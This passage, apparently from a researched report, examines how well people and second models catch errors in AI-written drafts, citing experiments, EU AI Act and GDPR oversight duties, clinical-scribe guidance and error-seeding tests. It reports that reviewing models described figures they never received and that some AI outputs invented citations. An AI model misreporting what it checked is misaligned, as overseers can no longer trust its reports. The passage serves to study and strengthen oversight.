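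Two things could explain why better-aimed checks did not lead to better answers. Models often report high confidence in wrong answers, as Villavicencio and colleagues acknowledge. The questions were also hard for people without medical training, and although a confidence score can help a reviewer choose which answers to check, it does not help her understand what she finds. One participant reported careful web searches and great confidence in the results, but got half of the questions right.

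In a much larger experiment, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 people a chatbot's answer to a question about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Some saw a confidence label or percentage with it, some saw sources, and some saw neither. These indicators slightly affected people's first impressions, such as how accurate they thought the answer was, but the effects disappeared once people learned whether the answer was correct. People were sceptical of medical answers whatever the indicator.

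The disappearance matters less than it seems, because reviewers have to decide before they know the truth, and a confidence score adds nothing after that. A bigger limitation is that the experiment measured people's impressions, not whether they checked the answer or found its errors.

Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight chatbot users, who understood confidence in different ways. Some took a percentage as the probability that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was accurate or the share that came from the cited source. One said that if the AI was very confident, it must have "double-checked", so she would not need to. A high score on a wrong answer would make a reader like her less likely to find the error than no score would.

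How an answer expresses uncertainty also affects how much people rely on it. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an experiment in which people relied less on wrong answers that began "I'm not sure, but...". An impersonal statement of uncertainty was less effective. In another experiment, which Warren and colleagues cite, highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer reduced reliance on wrong output but also led people to reject more correct output, so the effect may again be a change in their criterion for accepting output.

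Confidence displays score only the text a model wrote, so they can't flag omissions. If a discharge summary leaves out an allergy, for example, there is no sentence about it to highlight. The displays also don't flag a rule that the model misapplied with confidence.

### Explanations, sources and answering first

Explanations don't always help reviewers find errors, even though they could supply knowledge the reviewers lack. Villavicencio and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which explanations failed to reduce reliance on wrong answers or even increased it. Someone who does not know the subject often can't tell a good explanation from a bad one.

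Sources are more promising because the person checking can compare the answer with text the model did not write. Warren and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who checked an answer's sources got better at judging when to rely on it, although some still followed wrong answers. People often ignore links, but Warren and colleagues also cite research suggesting that people pay more attention to a source if the interface shows the relevant passage beside the answer.

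Showing the source passage beside the answer makes checking easier and should help reviewers catch wrong digits and invented quotations. It helps less when the error depends on something outside the passage, such as a footnote three pages later. Reviewers can also misread a passage that looks relevant, as doctors did in the dermatology experiment when they gave up correct answers.

Telling reviewers what kinds of error to expect might also help. Park and colleagues found that definitions of the error types helped the models they tested, but they did not try the definitions on people. Recchia and colleagues gave people research questions, but these did not improve people's accuracy.

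Another procedure makes the reviewer answer before she sees the AI's suggestion. It is one of several "cognitive forcing" designs, which make people think before they can accept a suggestion. Villavicencio and colleagues cite research by Buçinca and colleagues (2021), who found that these designs can reduce overreliance on AI.

Answering first does not guarantee that people will find the AI's errors, though. The dermatologists and Recchia and colleagues' freelancers both answered first, and neither group ended up more accurate than the AI alone. Answering first may still have helped them, since neither experiment included a group that saw the AI's answer from the start.

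Answering the question before reading the AI's answer exposes an error only if the reviewer's own answer differs from the AI's wrong one. If a factory manager would have mistakenly chosen 80 units of A and 20 of B herself, an AI's proposal of the same plan will only confirm her mistake. But answering first is one of the few procedures that could reveal omissions. A doctor who lists what a visit note must contain before she reads the draft can see which items are missing. For a long report, answering first could use up most of the time the AI saved.

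### The arithmetic of a second reviewer

Adding a second reviewer seems safer than trying to improve the first. Suppose each of two reviewers checks everything and misses 70% of the rule errors. If their misses are independent,

share that passes both = 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%

If the first reviewer misses 70% of the errors and the second misses exactly the same ones, 70% still get through and the second reviewer adds nothing. In general, the share that gets past both is 0.7 multiplied by the share of the first reviewer's misses that the second also misses. If that share is 85%, about 60% of the errors get through.

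If two reviewers each catch 30% of errors independently of each other, 49% of errors get through. Fewer may get through if the reviewers have different expertise. For example, one who knows accounting and one who knows environmental law may catch different errors. If they never catch the same ones, only 40% get through. An employer therefore gains more from a second reviewer with different expertise than from one who repeats the same check.

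Independence is unlikely, even if the reviewers never talk to each other. Both will tend to miss the errors that are hard to see, and two reviewers who read the same misleading table can make the same mistake. The calculation also assumes that the second reviewer works as hard as she would alone. Fahn and Li, in an opinion piece about AI in organisations, warn that people scrutinise work less once an algorithm has checked it. They refer to evidence but do not give figures.

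### A different model as the second reviewer

A model can act as the second reviewer at little cost. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested whether that model should differ from the one that wrote the draft. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 texts in Korean, including computer code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Each contained five planted errors, one of each type in the table. Three models from other companies then reviewed the texts, as did Claude in a new session without the conversation that had produced them. The table shows the percentage of each type of error that the reviewers found.

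| Error type | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong fact | 48 | 35 | 48 | 58 |
| Inconsistency | 37 | 33 | 38 | 53 |
| Context not taken into account | 13 | 9 | 9 | 26 |
| No way to recover from a failure | 19 | 7 | 16 | 34 |
| Missing function | 19 | 17 | 14 | 21 |

GPT-5.4 found 58% of the factual errors, compared with 48% for Claude. But it found only 26% of the errors of context. When it saw the text without the original request, it found 31% of them, the best result of any reviewer. Missing functions, a kind of omission, were also hard for every model to find.

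GPT-5.4 got 32.3% and Claude 28.6% on a score that combines the share of errors found with the share of flags that were right, but the difference could be due to chance. Claude scored higher on code and GPT-5.4 on tutorials. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, scored lower than Claude, so a different model is not always a better reviewer. Asking Claude to review its work a second time in the same session gave the lowest score of the ten arrangements Song tried.

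Claude and GPT-5.4 missed many of the same errors. In one set of reviews, Claude missed 94 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 missed 86. If the misses had been independent, both models would have missed about 54 of the same errors, but they shared 65 misses. Together they found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two separate Claude reviews. Two GPT-5.4 reviews came close to the mixed pair's rate, however, so much of the gain may have come from adding a better reviewer rather than from combining different models.

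Song's measurements are also rough. A program matched the reviewers' comments to the planted errors, partly by looking for shared keywords. The list of errors was in Korean, while 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in the set above were in English, so the program may have undercounted the errors Claude found. It also counted any comment that wasn't about a planted error as a false alarm, even if the comment was right. By that count, over 70% of GPT-5.4's flags were false alarms, and a person would have to sort through them.

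Better models overlook less when they have a more precise task. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gave models a long research report or a record of a coding session and asked whether the work met one specific requirement. People had labelled the right answer for all 2,458 items. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 94.7% on the research reports, and GPT-5.4 scored 89.4% on the coding sessions. Human annotators scored about the same, at 94.5% and 90.5%.

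The errors of three leading models, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, overlapped by an average of 16.1% on research and 20.6% on coding. Although low, these figures are well above what independent errors would produce. If overlap means the share of two models' combined errors that both made, two models that each got 8% of the items wrong independently would overlap by about 4%.

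Even so, an overlap of 16.1% makes a second model useful. Suppose that each of two models gets 8% of the requirements wrong. Their verdicts then differ on about 12% of the requirements, which a person can examine, and both are wrong on only about 2%. With one model alone, nothing would alert the person to any of the 8% it gets wrong. The person still has to decide correctly which model is right when the verdicts differ.

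Running the same model several times helps less. Peng and colleagues found that taking a majority vote across runs improved results, but most of the gain came within the first three to five votes. More votes cannot correct a mistake the model makes every time. Asking a model to check four or five requirements at once saved money but reduced accuracy on the coding sessions, often by more than ten percentage points.

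The high scores depend on somebody having written down the requirements. The models had to decide whether a report met a stated requirement, which is easier than noticing that one is missing from the list. Song's reviewers had no such list and missed most of the errors.

### Models that check their own work

Coding agents, models that can run commands on a computer, can test what they have written. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied ten of them on 89 tasks. They tested whether each agent's first complete solution to a task was correct and compared the result with what the agent's own checks found.

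The agents checked 99.5% of their complete solutions. They detected 61.4% of the wrong ones and repaired 49.4% of those they detected.

| Model | Wrong solutions detected | Detected errors repaired | Solutions right when the check found no error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 49.6% | 75.5% | 64.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 57.8% | 71.2% | 67.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | 53.8% | 75.7% | 62.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 48.9% | 67.9% | 55.8% |
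| Six Qwen models | 62.8–71.5% | 23.7–55.0% | 29.8–54.1% |
| Average of all ten | 61.4% | 49.4% | 51.5% |

In the interception formula, these rates are *a* = 0.995, *d* = 0.614 and *c* = 0.494, so the agents intercepted about 30% of their wrong solutions through their first round of checks. Failing to check accounted for almost none of the remaining 70%, so an instruction to "always verify" would achieve little here.

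A check that found no error was weak evidence that the solution was right, since on average only 51.5% of the solutions that passed were correct. The main reason is that 68% of the first complete solutions were wrong. The check caught most of these, but the ones it missed still made up almost half of the solutions that passed. Passing the check would be stronger evidence on easier tasks, where fewer first solutions are wrong.

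GPT-5.5 detected a smaller share of its errors than any of the Qwen models, but repaired many more of those it detected. Zhou and colleagues similarly found that stronger models make errors that are harder to spot. The stronger agents solved more tasks on the first attempt, so their wrong solutions came from harder tasks, which could explain the difference.

Self-checking was still worthwhile, as the share of correct solutions rose from 31.9% at the first complete attempt to 57.3% at the end. The exact detection rates are less certain, because Luo and colleagues used other models to label what the agents' checks had found. On 20 examples that people had reviewed, those models labelled 77% to 87% correctly.

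A coding agent can run its program and see whether it fails. A model reviewing a document has no equivalent test, but telling it what to check may help. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, two older models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, found 12.1% of 145 planted errors when given an ordinary review request. They found 22.2% when the request also told them to compare numbers in the abstract with the results, and descriptions of figures with the figures.

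A simple instruction nearly doubled detection, but the models still missed 78% of the errors. The comparison does not show whether false alarms also rose. Giving the models the figures lowered detection. When they had only the text, half of their reviews described figures they had not received. Anyone who took such a review as evidence that the figures had been checked would be misled.

### Choosing which cases people review

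If people cannot review everything well, an organisation can choose which cases to send them. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised 2026) presents a method for doing this when each case has one of two answers, such as true or false. The method starts with an AI that gives each case a probability *x* of being true. The probabilities must be calibrated, so that 90% of the cases with *x* = 0.9 are true.

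If the AI decides alone, it picks the likelier answer and is right with probability

max(*x*, 1 − *x*)

The researchers then measure *V*(*x*), the probability that a person who has seen *x* decides correctly. If accuracy is all that matters, the AI should decide a case whenever max(*x*, 1 − *x*) is higher than *V*(*x*), and a person should decide the rest. Nobody has to know why people make mistakes, because *V*(*x*) already includes the effects of laziness, overconfidence and misplaced trust.

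In an invented example, an AI assigns 95% confidence to 80 statements and 60% confidence to another 20. People who see these figures correctly judge 88% of the first group and 70% of the second.

| Who decides | Right out of 100 |
|---|---|
| People, with the AI's figures | 84.4 |
| The AI | 88 |
| The AI for the 80 confident cases, people for the other 20 | 90 |

Agarwal and colleagues tested the method with online participants who judged whether statements were true. When the AI was confident, people were less accurate than it was, even though they could see its estimate. They gave too much weight to their own information, and they put in less effort when the AI was confident. The best arrangement let the AI decide the confident cases and gave people the uncertain ones. Showing people the AI's estimates for those uncertain cases added almost nothing.

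When people had to decide every case, the estimates helped, and three levels (likely false, uncertain or likely true) worked about as well as exact percentages. The method predicted the accuracy of five arrangements in a second experiment to within 1.6 percentage points.

Whether people rely on AI too much or too little depends partly on how often it is right, which may explain why this experiment seems to conflict with those in which people followed AI too readily. In the medical experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, half of the AI's answers were wrong by design, so anyone who always accepted them would have scored 50%.

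The fact-checking experiment used GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024. Agarwal and colleagues also used the original participants' behaviour to estimate the results for GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from 2026. In this estimate, the best arrangement still sent some cases to people, though far fewer, and was only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide every case.

Allocating cases this way can reduce the total number of errors but leave some that nobody looks for. In the invented example, four of the 80 confident verdicts are wrong and no person sees them. An organisation may find that unacceptable if those four errors could injure someone. It should then weigh errors by the harm they could do, which can justify sending a person some cases that the AI judges more accurately than the person would.

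The method is also harder to apply to a draft than to a true-or-false question. A model's own confidence figures may not be calibrated. Sorting a report's statements by the AI's confidence in them also does not cover statements that the report should have included but didn't.

### Moving the check into specifications and tests

People can decide in advance what a correct draft must satisfy and have a program test it, instead of reading each draft for errors. Fahn and Li argue that software teams need to do this because nobody can review AI-written code line by line as fast as models produce it. They recommend moving the effort into specifications, constraints and tests. In mathematics, the program Lean can confirm that every step of a formal proof is valid, which leaves people to check that the theorem proved is the one they wanted.

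The same approach can work for part of an ordinary document. Fahn and Li mention a 237-page report by Deloitte Australia that cited nonexistent papers and misattributed a legal quotation. In October 2025, the firm agreed to refund part of its fee to the government. A rule could have required every reference to match a library catalogue and every quotation to appear word for word in the cited source. A program can apply such a rule to all the references in a report, including those that a tired or trusting reviewer might skip.

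A specification can also make omissions easier to see. If a visit note has a compulsory field for allergies, the AI scribe has to enter something, even if only "not discussed". A missing fact then appears as a blank or a false statement, which a doctor is more likely to notice than a fact the note simply leaves out. But this works only for omissions that the form's designers anticipated.

Rules that require judgement are the hardest to automate. A program can confirm that an emissions figure is in tonnes and appears in the table under the right year, but it may not be able to tell from a footnote whether the figure covers the whole company. Fahn and Li accept that strategy, policy analysis and much other work cannot be formally specified, and warn that firms may narrow people's jobs to whatever is easy to measure.

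For such work, they propose rewarding people for finding subtle errors, for example through promotion. They do not test this, and the small bonus in the emissions experiment had no clear effect. Promotion is a much stronger incentive, but it can only help reviewers who can recognise the errors.

A person still has to check the specification itself, but that is a much better use of time than checking each draft. If a rule applies to 1,000 drafts, an hour spent examining it amounts to less than four seconds per draft. However, a mistake in the rule can let the same error through in all 1,000.

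## What the law asks of human reviewers, and how their detection can be tested

Employers can choose among these remedies, but the law requires human review in some cases. A rule can require reviewers to check, which raises *a*, or to be able to find errors, which concerns *d*. When courts fine lawyers for citing invented cases, they enforce a duty to check. That works for invented cases, but it would help much less with errors that most reviewers miss even when they check.

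### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act imposes oversight duties for systems it classes as high-risk, based on what they are for and how people use them. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* contrasts a chatbot that answers employees' general questions with systems that rank job applicants or assess creditworthiness. A model that drafts memos may therefore fall outside these duties.

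The Act divides the work between providers, who supply a system, and deployers, who use it. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text as amended up to July 2026, the provider must supply the system in such a way that the people overseeing it are "enabled, as appropriate and proportionate" to do five things:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it, so that they can detect anomalies
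- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard or override the output
- stop the system

These requirements concern what overseers are able to do. The provider only has to make detection possible, and the article doesn't specify what share of errors an overseer must find. Awareness of automation bias is a particularly weak safeguard. The students in the prescribing experiment knew that the warnings were sometimes wrong, and most of them still followed a false one.

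Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, examine the legal implications of naming this bias in a statute. One difficulty is that the provider has to enable reviewers to be aware of it, while the deployer sets the deadlines and workloads that may make it worse.

Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". This comes closest to requiring a high *d*, but the article does not define competence or explain how a deployer should demonstrate it. According to IAPP, companies in practice point to an organisational chart and assume that this is enough. A chart can show who has authority, but not whether they would notice a wrong credit assessment.

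Article 14 explicitly requires a check only when a system identifies a person remotely from biometric data such as a face. The deployer may not act on the match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control or asylum. Separate checks stop one reviewer from copying the other, but both can still make the same mistake if the photograph is blurred.

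None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act and 2 August 2028 for systems under Annex I, which covers regulated products.

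The Omnibus also weakened a broader duty to train staff. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure a sufficient level of "AI literacy", but now they have to take measures to support its development, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. They don't have to guarantee that each person reaches a particular level of competence (AI Campus, *EU AI Act*, 2026). A company could therefore meet this duty by running a course, even if its staff find no more errors afterwards.

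### When a human decision counts as automated

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company might try to avoid this rule by having an employee approve each automated result. The Court of Justice of the European Union made that harder for credit scores in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023).

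A lender refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after receiving negative information about her from the German credit agency SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and roughly how it calculates scores, but it kept the individual factors and their weights secret. It added that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the actual decisions.

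The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It relied on a German court's finding that banks refuse the loan in almost all cases when the score is too low. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score to people like OQ, and the bank generally couldn't explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

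Such scoring is unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. For contracts and consent, the safeguards must include at least the right to have a human intervene. The applicant can then ask for a human to review the score, but the judgment does not address how well that person could recognise a wrong one.

The Court did not examine why banks followed the scores. Their staff may have deferred to the number, or the banks may have had a policy of refusing everyone below a threshold. The consultancy BCG therefore goes further than the judgment when it calls the case a textbook example of automation bias.

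The phrase "draws strongly" also describes how much a decision depends on a score, not how well people detect wrong scores. Suppose a bank's staff refuse 98 of 100 applicants with low scores. If only two scores were wrong and the staff overruled those two, their review was perfect. If 20 were wrong, they caught two at most. The refusal rate is 98% in both cases. The advantage of using this rate is that a court can establish it without knowing which scores were wrong.

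According to the World Economic Forum article on the oversight paradox, data protection regulators require the reviewer to have the authority to overrule the decision and the knowledge to weigh all the relevant data. A token review does not meet this standard, and neither does a refusal rate alone. The article proposes also requiring reviewers to demonstrate that they can override the system.

### Guidance on AI-written clinical notes

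Official guidance on AI scribes has the opposite emphasis from the AI Act. It tells clinicians to check every note but gives little detail on what would make the check work. Atiku (2026), in *Regulating the drafting fiction*, analysed 74 English-language documents from governments, regulators and health systems. Verification was the central safeguard in the 13 that dealt directly with AI scribes.

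The documents differ on what verification means. The Australasian Institute of Digital Health wants the clinician to confirm that the note is "true, accurate, and complete". Ontario's privacy commissioner wants someone to review the note for accuracy before it enters the record, and the software to mark unreviewed notes and block their disclosure. The software can require a review step, but a clinician could presumably clear the mark without reading the note.

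They also warn about different errors, which a clinician would need different evidence to find.

| Issuer | What it warns about | What a clinician needs to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care | "Mediation" in place of "medication" | Usually just the note |
| The same | A diagnosis nobody made, or a missing treatment step | Memory of the visit, or a recording |
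| Hywel Dda University Health Board in Wales | "Does" in place of "does not" | Memory of the visit, or a recording |
| NHS England | Overreliance on the scribe | Evidence about the clinician, not the note |

Rereading the note might satisfy a general duty to review it, but would reliably reveal only the error in the top row. The guidance often doesn't specify whether the clinician should compare the note with her memory, the transcript, the audio or what the patient confirms. Few of the documents on scribes specify how long a careful review should take or how a clinic should protect that time.

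Atiku also cites a test in which a health technology centre in south-west England found errors in summaries from every product it tried. Accuracy changed as suppliers updated their software, so a clinician who has learned one version's typical mistakes may be looking for the wrong ones a few months later.

One person chose and coded all the documents, and the search covered only material in English. The analysis covers what the documents contain, not what clinicians do. A hospital may have detailed local instructions that Atiku's search did not find.

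### Who should answer for a missed error

Atiku uses the term "drafting fiction" for the convention that an AI-written note remains a draft until a clinician approves it. The convention lets a hospital use the software while promising patients that a professional vouches for the record. He argues that if the clinician had neither time nor support for a real review, her signature mainly makes her answerable for an error the system helped create. He wants clinicians to keep verifying notes, but he wants the organisations that require this to define a reasonable check and provide the time for it.

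This criticism is strongest where the check could not have revealed the error. Punishing a doctor for a dose that an interpreter got wrong would not have protected the patient, and it may hide the cause if the hospital then closes the case and keeps the same procedure. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, the economics researcher Johannes Walter similarly criticizes people who stop worrying about AI once a human "looks over it".

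Defenders of personal responsibility can reply that people who will answer for an error have a reason to look for it. The earlier cost comparison shows when that reason is strong enough. The reviewer with a *d* of 0.8 skipped a £20 check because she bore only a tenth of the loss. If liability makes her bear half of it, she gains £40 by checking, which is more than the check costs. A reviewer with a *d* of 0.1 gains only £10 even if she bears all of the loss, so liability alone never makes that check worthwhile for her.

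She might also respond to liability by learning the rules she doesn't know or passing the draft to an expert, which would protect readers. Or she might reject nearly everything or stop using the system, as some of the users Woods described did. There is little evidence about which response is most common. Records of court sanctions, for example, cannot show how many lawyers started checking because of the sanctions.

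Another reason to keep a responsible person is that she can act on errors that others find. If a pharmacist reports that an AI scribe keeps leaving allergies out of patients' notes, somebody must have the authority to correct the notes and switch the scribe off. A person with that authority is useful even if her own *d* is close to zero.

It seems fair to blame a reviewer for skipping a check that would have exposed the error, such as looking up a court case that the AI had invented. When most competent reviewers would have made the check and still missed the error, the organisation is better placed to prevent the next one, because it chooses the software, the reviewers and the time they get. Telling these situations apart requires knowing how often competent reviewers find that type of error, which few organisations measure.

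### Measuring detection with seeded errors

A simple way to check whether reviewers are missing errors is to compare how often they reject outputs with how often the system is wrong. In BCG's example, a company expects 20% of answers to be wrong, but reviewers flag only 5%. Unless the system has become more accurate than expected, they catch at most a quarter of the errors, even if every flag is right.

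A flag rate that matches the expected error rate is weak evidence that a reviewer can detect errors, though. If 200 of 1,000 answers are wrong, someone who flags 200 at random would match the expected 20% but catch only about 40 of the wrong ones.

An organisation can measure detection directly with seeded errors. It picks the error types that matter, puts known examples into ordinary drafts, and counts how many the reviewers flag. It also counts how often they flag correct passages. The table shows invented results for a test with 40 errors of each type.

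| Error type | Found | Share found | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong digits | 34 of 40 | 85% | 71–93% |
| Rule errors | 12 of 40 | 30% | 18–45% |
| Omissions | 6 of 40 | 15% | 7–29% |

The interval is the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. If *r* is the share found and *n* the number of seeded errors, a standard formula (the Wilson interval) gives

interval = [*r* + 1.92/*n* ± 1.96 × √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + 0.96/*n*²)] ÷ (1 + 3.84/*n*)

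For 12 errors found out of 40, the interval is roughly 18% to 45%. The test therefore shows that these reviewers miss more than half of such errors, but not whether they find a fifth or two fifths of them. With 120 found out of 400, the interval would narrow to 26–35%. The formula treats the seeded errors as independent examples of their type. If all 40 break the same rule, the result applies only to that rule. The emissions experiment had this problem because it used only a few tables.

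Overall, the reviewers found 52 of 120 errors, or 43%. That average doesn't reflect the detection rate for any of the three error types, and it depends on the mix the tester chose. With 100 wrong digits and ten of each of the other two types, the same reviewers would find about 90 of 120 errors, or 75%. A manager could therefore raise the score by seeding more wrong digits.

False alarms matter here, as in signal detection theory, because if reviewers flag 30% of rule errors but also 25% of correct passages, they can barely tell the two apart. But an unseeded passage may contain a genuine error, so somebody who knows the subject has to examine the flags on those passages before counting them as false alarms.

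The 30% also understates *d*, because people leave some passages unchecked in normal work. The share they flag corresponds to *a* × *d*. Suppose logs show that the reviewers opened the relevant source for 30 of the 40 rule errors, and that all 12 errors they found were among those 30. Then *a* is 75% and *d* is 40%. Requiring them to open every source would raise the share found to about 40% at most, if the unopened cases were no easier. To find more, they would need to know the rules better or have a different kind of check.

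### Seeding errors into live work

Airport security already uses a version of this method, called threat image projection. Software inserts images of weapons or explosives into X-rays of real bags during normal screening, then tells the screener that the threat was a test. BCG recommends similarly planting errors in AI output and alerting reviewers who miss them. It believes these alerts are often enough to keep people careful, but it offers no data.

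The feedback could help, because office reviewers rarely get any. Seeding also makes errors more common. In the signal detection model from earlier, a reviewer with a sensitivity of 3 misses 51% of errors when 1% of statements are wrong. If seeding raises the error rate to 3% and she adjusts her criterion accordingly, she misses 37%. Readers benefit while the seeding continues, but the test overstates how well she would do without it.

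The airport method only partly transfers to reviewing AI output. A reviewer who doesn't know a rule may learn little from an alert that she missed an error, unless someone explains the rule. Also, the fake gun exists only on the screen, whereas a wrong dose that a tester puts into a message can reach the patient.

The tester therefore has to hold back each document until every planted error the reviewer missed has been removed. Searching for the original wording may not find them all, because a reviewer may reword a sentence and keep the mistake. The reviewers in the table missed 68 errors. If each of those had a 1% chance of being left in, there would be about an even chance that at least one reached a reader. For prescriptions or court filings, it is safer to plant errors in copies of past work, although reviewers who realise that it is a test may check more carefully than usual.

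Realistic errors are also hard to obtain. Errors that a tester invents may be cruder than those a model makes. Testers can instead collect errors that models have made, but the collection will contain only errors that somebody noticed. If nobody has yet noticed a type of error, the test will leave it out, and the measured detection rate will be too high.

BCG warns that too many planted errors use up the time AI was supposed to save, while too few have little effect on reviewers. Staff may also resent being tricked, so an employer should announce that it plants errors without revealing when. It should also be wary of ranking individuals by the results, because chance alone could easily explain why one reviewer finds 16 of 40 rule errors and another finds 12.
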